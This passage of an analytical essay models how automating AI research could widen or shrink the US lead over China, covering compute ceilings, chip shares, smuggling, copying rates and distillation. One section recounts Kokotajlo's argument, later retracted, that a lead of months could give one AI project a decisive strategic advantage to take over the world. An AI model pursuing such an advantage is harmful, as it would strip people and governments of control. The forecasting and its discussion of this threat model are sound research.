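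Extra AI researchers will help more than the table suggests if labour is scarcer than equal weights imply, but less if compute is scarcer, so the objection does not show that the ceiling is high. Compute takes a large share of research budgets, which is some evidence that it already matters more than labour.

### A thousand times the talent

In *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the speed-up without choosing a σ. They asked how much faster software would improve if AI systems matched the best human researcher, worked 30 times as fast, and outnumbered the company's researchers 30 to one. That is 900 times the labour, or roughly 1,000. They settled on a 25-fold speed-up.

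They built one version of the estimate in steps:

1. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking. Informal polls asked researchers how much they would slow down with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the answer to suit work at leading companies, extended it to a thirtieth, and got 22% of full speed. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
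2. Having 30 times as many researchers, who can watch every experiment and plan the next one, multiplies the pace by 3.
3. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
4. Copies of one AI share its blind spots, which cuts the pace by roughly half.

The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. A second version starts from the survey of five AI researchers that Forethought also used and gives 24, with an interval from 5 to 112. A third multiplies the gains from all the ways AI could help and gives 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside as too high. Comparing only 26 and 24 would overstate how well the estimates agree, and the critical compute penalty is based partly on a poll of six people.

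With equal weights, a 25-fold speed-up from 1,000 times the labour corresponds to a σ of about 0.96. But the 25 includes a factor of 2.5 for better researchers, which the production function ignores. Without it, the speed-up is 10, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83, the lower end of Davidson's range.

The speedup could also exceed 25-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems vastly better than any human at research to speed up progress 250-fold, because they would choose much better experiments. With equal weights, the production function rules out a 250-fold speedup if σ is below about 0.89.

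The AI Futures Project uses the 25-fold figure to argue that it would matter little if China had more researchers. If 1,000 times the talent yields only 25 times the speed, it says, two to four times the talent "barely even registers". But the first extra researchers help the most. With equal weights on labour and compute and a σ of 0.8, four times the labour raises effort 1.9-fold. The argument is stronger if compute has a much larger weight than labour. With a weight six times as large, the gain is only about 20%.

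In December 2025, the group replaced the model behind this forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before that point.

### What a ceiling does to a six-month lead

The next example shows how a ceiling changes the gap between two developers with equal chips. As in the earlier examples, software doubles every 4.5 months before automation and r is 1.39. Here λ is 1. When the leader automates its research, its labour immediately rises 1,000-fold and then keeps rising with the software level. Its compute for experiments stays fixed, and labour and compute have equal weights. The follower goes through the same change six months later.

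If experiments did not need compute, research effort would also rise 1,000-fold, and the growth equation would reach infinity in less than a day. Allowing for a shortage of compute gives more believable results.

| Months since the leader automated | Ratio if σ = 0.5 (ceiling 2) | Ratio if σ = 0.8 (ceiling 16) | Ratio if σ = 0.91 (ceiling about 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 12 | 56 |
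| 6 | 3.2 | 18 | 130 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 24 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The gap peaks at about 8 months of software progress at the old pace if σ is 0.5, 19 months if σ is 0.8, and 32 months if σ is 0.91. It then shrinks in all three cases, and within two years it is smaller than it was before anyone automated AI research.

The gap shrinks because effort has stopped growing while ideas are still getting harder to find, so both developers slow down, as they do when r is below 1. If effort sits exactly at the ceiling, the ratio after month 6 is

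ratio = [(1 + kt) / (1 + k(t − 6))]^(1/β)

where t is months since the leader automated and k is β times the old growth rate times the ceiling. As t grows, the six-month difference matters less and less, and the ratio approaches 1.

This can happen before effort reaches the ceiling. If σ is 0.91, the leader's effort is only about 70 times its old level when the follower automates. By then, each doubling of software raises effort by less than a fifth but makes improvements about 65% harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating after the jump in labour, r would have to be above 3 if σ is 0.91, and above 6 if σ is 0.8. Almost all estimates of r are lower.

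The peak is this high only if AI labour arrives all at once. If developers automate gradually, the follower starts to benefit before the leader has had the full speed-up to itself for six months, so the peak is lower.

The table also assumes that better software does not reduce the computing power needed for useful experiments. If it does, as Davidson argues, both inputs grow with the software level and the ceiling disappears. The fixed stock of chips still limits the initial speed-up, to about eightfold at a σ of 0.8, but progress accelerates from there whenever r is above 1. With r at 1.39, the software level in the equation reaches infinity in under three months, before a follower six months behind has automated its research.

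## Allowing for unequal computing power in the two countries

The examples so far treat the follower as a delayed copy of the leader, with the same chips and the same rate of progress once it reaches the same point. But China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. After full automation, the researchers are AIs that run on chips, so a country with fewer chips has a smaller research workforce and can run fewer experiments. Its AI improves more slowly from the same starting point, and the US lead, measured in months, grows.

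### What a fifth of the chips does to research speed

Let C be a developer's stock of chips. The number of AI researchers it can run is proportional to C times the software level A, so the growth equation becomes

growth rate = c · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Two developers at the same software level improve their software at rates that differ only by the factor C^λ. A developer with a fifth of the leader's chips improves its software a fifth as fast if λ is 1, and about a tenth as fast if λ is 1.4, the value in Chan and colleagues' case. The disadvantage is smaller if λ is below 1. The developer improves its software 30% as fast as the leader if λ is 0.75, and 62% as fast if λ is 0.3, the value of the penalty for parallel work in the earlier run of Forethought's model.

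Scarce compute for experiments doesn't change these percentages, because a developer with a fifth of the AI labour and a fifth of the experiments has a fifth of the research effort, however easily labour and experiments can replace each other.

Before full automation, human researchers also reduce the disadvantage of having fewer chips. Suppose labour and compute matter equally, σ is 1, and a Chinese developer has as many researchers as an American one but a fifth of the chips. The Chinese developer's research effort is then 45% of the American developer's. Once AI does all the research, that falls to 20%.

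This helps explain why unequal chips have not made the Chinese lag grow year after year. If both sides expand their research at the same rate, the growth equation implies that the follower's software ends up at a lower level than the leader's but improves at the same percentage rate, because the follower still has easier ideas left to find. If the follower has 45% of the leader's research effort and r is 1.39, the leader's software stays about three times as good. With software doubling every 4.5 months, that is a lag of seven months, close to the measured six. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out China's smaller training runs, which would lengthen the lag, and copying, which would shorten it.

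After full automation, the handicap affects speed at every level. Suppose the leader takes T months to get from full automation to some higher software level, and the follower's research is s times slower. The follower needs s · T months for the same climb, so

lead at that level = initial lead + (s − 1) · T

where s is the compute ratio raised to the power λ. Take a six-month lead, a fivefold compute ratio and λ at 1. The follower reaches the level that took the leader six months in 30 months, and it started six months late, so the lead at that level is 30 months. The rule holds whether progress accelerates or slows down, because the follower goes through the same stages at a lower speed.

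A US advantage in chips could produce the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic forecasts, which acceleration alone could not. If the US has five times the chips, the rule gives a lead of 12 to 24 months at that same level when λ is between about 0.43 and 0.86.

### How many chips each country has

In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It expected those shares to hold through 2027, which would give the United States five times as much compute as China.

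Newer figures suggest a larger difference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%. Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second.

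Those Chinese figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines evidence from indictments, missing shipments and China's grey market. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. Counting the smuggled chips raises China's share to between 8% and 9%.

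China's computing power also includes chips rented abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected China to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled, as 정 reported in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (2026). If the trend from before new American rules on renting continued, the total would reach 8.8 million a year later. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses its overseas compute, which suggests that its pace depends directly on its supply of chips.

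The choice of unit can double China's measured share of AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also uses Epoch AI's data, puts that share at about 11%, but it measures compute by the electrical power the chips draw. Chinese chips do less computation per watt. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. OpenAI had about twice as much compute per megawatt at the end of 2025.

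Chinese officials and academics sometimes cite much higher shares for China. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%, as Li reported in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). Computing capacity includes more than AI chips, so these figures are weak evidence of which country can run more AI researchers.

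| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate, all advanced AI chips | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Epoch AI, chips owned at the end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 14 |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips added | over 70% (five companies) | 8–9% | about 8 |
| AI Futures Project's newer assumption for 2026 | 87% | 11% | 8 |

The last row comes from an early draft of the *Compute Forecast*.

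### The largest project on each side

A country's chips contribute to an intelligence explosion only if the developer that automates its research can use them. In both countries, the chips are spread among many companies, and most do other work, such as choosing advertisements.

The AI Futures Project therefore also compared the largest single projects. It forecast that China would start pooling its compute in 2026 and gather 10% of the world's total in one national effort, while the leading American company would have 15% to 20%. The US advantage would be fivefold between the two countries but only 1.5 to 2 times between their largest projects, which is the main reason China trails by only three to six months in *AI 2027*.

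Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has data for checking the American half of that forecast. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI had about 8% of the world's stock, roughly half of what the forecast expected for 2026 and 2027. But its share is rising. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

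The forecast's assumption that China would pool two thirds of its chips looks doubtful, because China's leading models still come from competing companies. All the chips in China, including smuggled ones, came to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. If China had pooled two thirds of them, OpenAI would have had 1.4 times as many. If the best-supplied Chinese developer instead had between a tenth and a fifth of the national total, OpenAI had between five and nine times as many as that developer.

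The largest data centres in the two countries also differ greatly in capacity. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on how much power the buildings could use, worked out from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and on which chips probably filled them, inferred from Huawei's sales. The ratio between projects could be quite different from 14, because a developer can use several sites, and Horinger held only about 11% of all the chips of its main type that Huawei had sold.

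Developers can also change how they split their computing power between R&D and serving customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between the two. If a Chinese developer with a fifth of OpenAI's chips put three quarters of them into R&D, OpenAI's advantage in research compute would fall from fivefold to 3.3-fold. OpenAI could respond by serving fewer customers.

A ratio of 5 between American and Chinese computing power is a reasonable main case. A ratio of 2 would fit if China pools its chips, and 10 if it doesn't and also loses access to smuggled and rented chips. Anthropic cites a study that estimates the ratio at about 11 if the United States tightens its restrictions.

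### A six-month lead with unequal chips

As an illustration, the next table applies the rule for the lead to those three ratios. Each case starts with a six-month lead at full automation, and the table shows the lead at the software level that the leader reaches six months later.

| λ | Follower has half the chips | Follower has a fifth | Follower has a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
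| 0.75 | 10 months | 20 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 16 months | nearly 5 years | over 12 years |

The largest numbers are not believable. A follower would keep its human researchers at work, so automation could not leave it slower than before. If automation makes the leader's software progress eight times as fast, the median in Forethought's model, the leader can be at most about eight times as fast as the follower. Leads of several years also give the follower time to obtain more chips, which the rule assumes it doesn't do.

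Even so, λ matters as much as the number of chips. Depending only on λ, a fivefold shortage adds four months or two years to the lead.

Unequal chips also overturn the earlier result that the follower catches up in software when r is below 1. In the example with r at 0.7, λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes one month, the ratio fell from 11 to less than 2 by month 24. If the follower has a fifth of the chips, it instead rises to 17 at month 12 and 24 at month 24. In the long run it approaches

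ratio = (compute ratio)^(r/(1−r))

which is about 43 in this example. The follower still benefits from easier ideas, but it has too few researchers to exploit them quickly. With r at 0.5, the long-run ratio would be 5.

If there is a limit on how good software can get, the gap still closes eventually, but this takes longer. The next table uses the earlier run of Forethought's model, which assumes a six-month lead, and shows the gap in years of progress at the old pace.

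| Months since the leader automated | Equal chips | Half the chips | A fifth | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The peak gap is only slightly larger when the follower has a fifth as many chips as the leader, at about three years instead of about two and a half with equal chips. But the follower stays behind for longer. After two years, a follower with equal chips has almost caught up, while one with a fifth as many is still more than a year behind.

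All these figures are for software. The difference in AI labour is larger, because the leader also has more chips to run its software on. On Chan and colleagues' path, the leader's software is 3.1 times as good at month 6. With five times the chips, it has more than 15 times the AI labour.

### Models in which AI also improves the chips

The calculation has held each country's supply of chips fixed. Economists and forecasters have also built models in which the supply grows, and in some of them AI speeds up that growth.

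Many of these models follow a compute-centric framework that Davidson published in 2023. In this framework, an AI system's capability depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive work needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do 20% of it. Effective compute grows in the model as companies spend more on training, chips get better, and software gets more efficient. AI takes over a growing share of the work on chips and software, and in Davidson's simulations this made progress from 20% to 100% about 2.5 times as fast.

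In this framework, a shortage of chips sets a follower back in two ways. First, its training runs are smaller. A developer that trains with a fifth of the compute needs software five times as efficient to match the leader. That puts it a year behind if effective compute grows fivefold a year, and about four months behind if it grows a hundredfold. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Faster progress therefore shortens the delay from smaller training runs, provided the follower's own software improves as fast. Second, the follower has fewer chips for research, so its software improves more slowly than the leader's.

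The AI Futures Model represents the research process in more detail. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a developer can run, and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much it learns from them. The model takes compute growth as given, so it leaves out the effect of AI designing or building chips.

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek brought hardware back in 2026 with a model of software and hardware research that feed each other. The growth equation shows why the combination matters. If better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers, and those researchers work on both, progress accelerates when

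r for software + r for hardware > 1

Progress can accelerate even if r is below 1 for both software and hardware. For example, if r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware, software progress slows down on its own, but the two together accelerate.

Historical returns to hardware research look high. Forethought calculates that each doubling of all hardware R&D has produced five doublings of computing power per dollar. Future returns will probably be lower, because AI would at first replace only the thinking in that work and chips will approach physical limits. Forethought roughly estimates a 75% chance that software and chip design together could sustain acceleration, compared with 50% for software alone. Its estimate rises to 90% if robots also built the factories and the chips.

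### What better and more numerous chips would do for China

Better chip designs would probably hurt China at first. A new design is useful only to a country that can get it made, and the best factories are in Taiwan and depend on equipment from the United States and its allies. Forethought expects an intelligence explosion driven by software and chip design to involve the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The chip ratio could therefore rise well above 5 during the explosion. Chinese AI could also work on Chinese manufacturing problems, but it would start later and with fewer researchers.

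An intelligence explosion based on building more chips would suit China better. It would require new factories, power stations and robots, and Forethought thinks China and the Gulf states may play a large part because of their industrial base and more permissive regulation. Forethought estimates that chip production could increase about 100,000-fold before it ran out of energy on Earth.

The slow pace of factory construction limits how much this could help. If software reaches its limit within a year or two, the number of chips will hardly have changed. Forethought also describes a path in which a software explosion stalls after roughly a thousandfold improvement and a slower, hardware-based one begins later. The follower could catch up in software during the stall, and the next lead would depend on who could build more hardware. A leader with better software would still have a head start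 in designing the factories.

The AI Futures Project reaches a similar view by considering when an intelligence explosion might happen. It expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still rely partly on smuggled chips. It thought China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement of American export controls was mediocre, though strict enforcement might delay this until the late 2030s. China's plentiful electricity would also matter more by then, since chips would no longer be the tightest constraint. If the intelligence explosion doesn't happen until the 2030s, the group wrote, "China will be in a strong position".

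Recent evidence supports the first half of that forecast better than the second. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing technology by stacking circuits, and its first such AI chip is due in 2030.

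In the AI Futures Project's newer figures, China's share rises from 11% in 2026 to almost 16% by the end of the decade, while the American share falls from 87% to 84%. The American share would then be about 5 times China's, down from 8 times. With λ at 1, Chinese research would run at 19% of the American speed instead of 13%. On these figures, a few years' delay would make China's position less weak, but a strong position would require the larger changes in chipmaking that the group expects in the 2030s.

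### Whether algorithms matter more than chips

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

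China has enough chips for a training run of that size, so it could train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models if its developers knew how. If each H100-equivalent sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a typical rate for training, the chips at Horinger could do 10^26 operations in about five weeks. If Huawei's chips worked only half as efficiently in practice, the run would take about ten weeks.

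Finding out how to train a strong model takes more compute than training it. At the same rate, Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have done 10^26 operations in less than three days. Almost all of the company's compute must therefore go to other uses, mainly serving customers and running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures are good evidence that China can train strong models despite its shortage of chips, but they don't show that it can discover new methods as fast as the US.

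Some algorithms also depend on compute to work well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. According to the published literature, innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, which left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

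They found most of it by training models of different sizes. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and its advantage over the design it replaced grew with training compute. When they extrapolated that trend to the largest models of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Developers with only small models would have seen far slower progress from the same ideas.

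This matters less between the United States and China than it first appears, because the gains in that research grew as compute increased many thousandfold, while the two countries' training runs may differ by a factor of five or ten. If the trend in Davidson's earlier invented example holds, a follower with runs a fifth of the size would lose about a sixth of the efficiency gain. In another of his invented examples, a year's new algorithms give a 3.3-fold gain at the new scale and a 2.5-fold gain at a third of it, which implies that the same follower would lose about a third. Either loss would be a real handicap, but a much smaller one than doing research at a fifth of the speed.

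The claims of Kaplan and of Gundlach's team are therefore compatible. Algorithms can supply most of the progress even if a large stock of chips makes them much easier to discover and somewhat more useful. The size of the American lead depends more on how many experiments and AI researchers each side can run than on the size of its final training runs. A follower that can learn the leader's results without repeating the research avoids most of the disadvantage of having less computing power for research.

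## Allowing for what the follower can buy and copy

In the calculations so far, the follower has made every discovery itself. Real followers also read the leader's papers, hire its staff, rent its chips and train on its models' outputs. The gap therefore depends on whether copying narrows it faster than acceleration widens it.

### A lead of months, and a retraction

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of less than a year could be enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reasoned from the Industrial Revolution. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have beaten the rest of the world combined. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, the equivalent lead would be between four months and three years.

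Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how one project could get that far ahead. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the most hoarded ideas has the most to work with, discovers new ones fastest, and adds to its hoard. Britain tried to keep its industrial inventions at home and failed. But he expected an AI company to leak less than a whole economy, and it would need to keep its secrets for much less time. He also doubted that leaks, spying or the pressure to sell would speed up along with the technology, because people and companies would still work at human speed.

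Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in clock time. If two identical cars enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the earlier examples, the follower with equal chips behaves like the second car.

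Now suppose the leading project makes only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public discoveries. This is like the first car getting most of its acceleration from a wind that blows on both cars. The distance between the cars grows only slightly, and the second car covers it in much less time.

In the extreme case, the follower shares all the extra speed and the capability gap stays fixed. If both sides speed up tenfold, a six-month lead is still a gap of six months' progress at the old pace, which the follower now covers in about 18 days. With no sharing, a tenfold speed-up turned the same lead into a gap of five years' progress at the old pace.

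With Kokotajlo's 10%, the result is close to the extreme case. Suppose the leader moves at ten times the old pace, and a follower that makes no discoveries of its own and uses only the public ones moves at nine times. After a year, the gap has tripled from 6 to 18 months of progress at the old pace. At its pace, the follower would cover that gap in two months.

The 10% figure is for one company in a crowded field and is probably far too low for the United States as a whole. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and keep much of their best work secret. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company that started with 30% of the relevant research would probably gain a decisive advantage. The gap between the two countries depends on how much American progress reaches China, and how soon.

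One reader of the retraction objected that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough.

### Copying in the growth equation

The growth equation gives a threshold for "enough". Let D be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two software levels. The copying rate κ (kappa) is the fraction of D that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Because D is a logarithm, halving it turns a ninefold ratio into a threefold one. With equal chips, the follower's growth rate becomes

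follower's growth rate = c · A_F^(λ−β) + κ · D

where A_F is the follower's software level. The leader's growth rate is c · A_L^(λ−β), with nobody ahead to copy. The gap changes at the difference between the two rates:

dD/dt = c · A_L^(λ−β) − c · A_F^(λ−β) − κ · D

A software level 1% higher raises the growth rate by (λ−β)%. For small gaps, the first two terms therefore differ by about (λ−β) · g · D, where g is the leader's growth rate, and

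dD/dt ≈ [(λ−β) · g − κ] · D

The gap widens only if (λ−β) · g is larger than κ. When r is 1 or less, λ−β is zero or negative, so any copying shrinks the gap between developers with equal chips.

In Chan and colleagues' case, λ−β is 0.39 and g starts at 0.154 a month, so their product is 0.06. To stop the gap from growing at the start, the follower must close 6% of it each month, a rate that on its own would halve the gap in about 11.5 months. Once progress is ten times faster, the follower must close the gap ten times faster too, which on its own would halve it in about five weeks.

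Lower returns make the follower's task much easier. With Tadepalli's r of 1.07 and λ at 1, the follower has nearly six years at the starting pace to halve the gap, and still has about seven months at ten times that pace.

Nobody has measured κ. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an agreement to pause AI development, uses 10.6% a month, which halves the gap in about six and a half months. Gan chose this rate to fit the judgement in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* that a follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than the lead because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's model, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan measures the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of in logarithms, so 10.6% is only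 a rough guide to κ here.

The next table illustrates the ratio of two developers' software levels when they have equal chips and one has a six-month lead. It applies several copying rates to Chan and colleagues' path. In the last column, copying starts at Gan's rate and speeds up in proportion to the leader's research.

| Months since the leader automated | No copying | Copying halves the gap in 11.5 months | Copying halves it in 6.5 months | 6.5 months at first, then faster |
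|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 51 | 8.3 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

At Gan's rate, the gap narrows for about eight months, until the leader's pace has nearly doubled, and then begins to widen. Copying at a steady rate therefore delays the widening but does not prevent it. If copying speeds up along with research, the gap never begins to widen.

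The same distinction matters for a follower with few chips, which discovers less and has to copy more. If the leader moves at a steady pace, a follower that does no research of its own settles at a lag of 1/κ months, however fast that pace is. At Gan's rate, the lag is about nine months. If the leader becomes ten times as fast and κ does not change, the lag is still nine months, but it equals almost eight years of progress at the old pace. If κ also rises tenfold, the lag falls to about four weeks.

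### Which kinds of copying speed up

**Published papers** spread ideas quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a system that scored 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI heard that Anthropic had done so in about two weeks.

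Automated researchers could do the reading and reprogramming much faster than people can, but they would still have to train the new model. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood an innovation on the day of its release might need three months for the training run. If the leader were moving at ten times the old pace, it would make what used to be two and a half years of progress in those three months. Leaders could also publish less.

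Sharing goes both ways, since American companies read DeepSeek's papers too. It may also speed up the whole field. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models several developers that share improvements and finds that progress can become self-sustaining across the field even when no single developer could sustain it alone. Like Kokotajlo's wind, this effect could accelerate progress without widening the lead.

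**Hired staff** carry know-how that never appears in papers. So far the best-paid jobs have been at American companies. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States is slowing to a trickle, which should leave China with more of the people who could reproduce American work.

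Hiring a rival's employees will hardly become a faster way to acquire knowledge. Someone who takes three months to change employers brings knowledge that is three months old, and if research is moving ten times as fast, it is as outdated as two-and-a-half-year-old knowledge would be today. People will also know fewer of the details once AI does the research. A departing employee could still pass on one crucial idea, and some might take files, which is theft and needs separate treatment.

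**Rented chips** raise the follower's own research speed, so they belong in the compute ratio and not in κ. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to extend the law to remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

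A company can rent chips within days, much faster than it can build a data centre. But the number of chips for rent would not grow faster just because software improved faster. The leader would probably also want those chips more, since each one could run more and better AI researchers.

**Paid access to the leader's models** automatically becomes more useful as the leader advances, because each new American model is a better research assistant from the day it goes on sale and the customer doesn't have to reproduce it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and refine its own software. This channel is limited because the seller decides what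 to sell, how much of it and to whom.

**Open weights** would give the follower the whole model at once, including the ability to run it on its own chips. At present, open weights mostly benefit the United States, since the leading open models are mostly Chinese. Developers in both countries may be becoming less open. Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI notes that Alibaba already does. Meta, once the main American advocate of open models, has also backed away from releasing its best ones. A leader whose model could automate research would have little reason to release its weights.

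### How much distillation explains

Distillation works on models that the follower can query but not download. The follower sends a strong model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

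The three American agencies described a far larger operation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and proxy services known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when one stopped working. The agencies concluded that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development.

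An American official familiar with talks on the subject in July said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations and replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

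The agencies' list of models is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it does not show how much each Chinese model gained. Some of the list also looks wrong. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5.

DeepSeek's experiments give a better idea of what distillation can do. It distilled R1 into smaller models based on Qwen and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 scored 71.5%, a version with 32 billion weights scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. The method needed only about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

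From this and a few similar cases, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can reduce training compute several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings are largest on narrow tests, so distilled models may look better on benchmarks than they are. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the follower needs its own chips.

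Suppose the saving is threefold. At Chan and colleagues' starting pace, a threefold improvement in software takes about seven months, so a six-month lag might be about 13 months without distillation. This rough estimate makes the American official's view plausible, and it is near the lower end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic forecasts if the United States closes off both distillation and the extra chips. The other view could also be right, because a developer without good engineers and algorithms of its own could not have got within 13 months of the leader.

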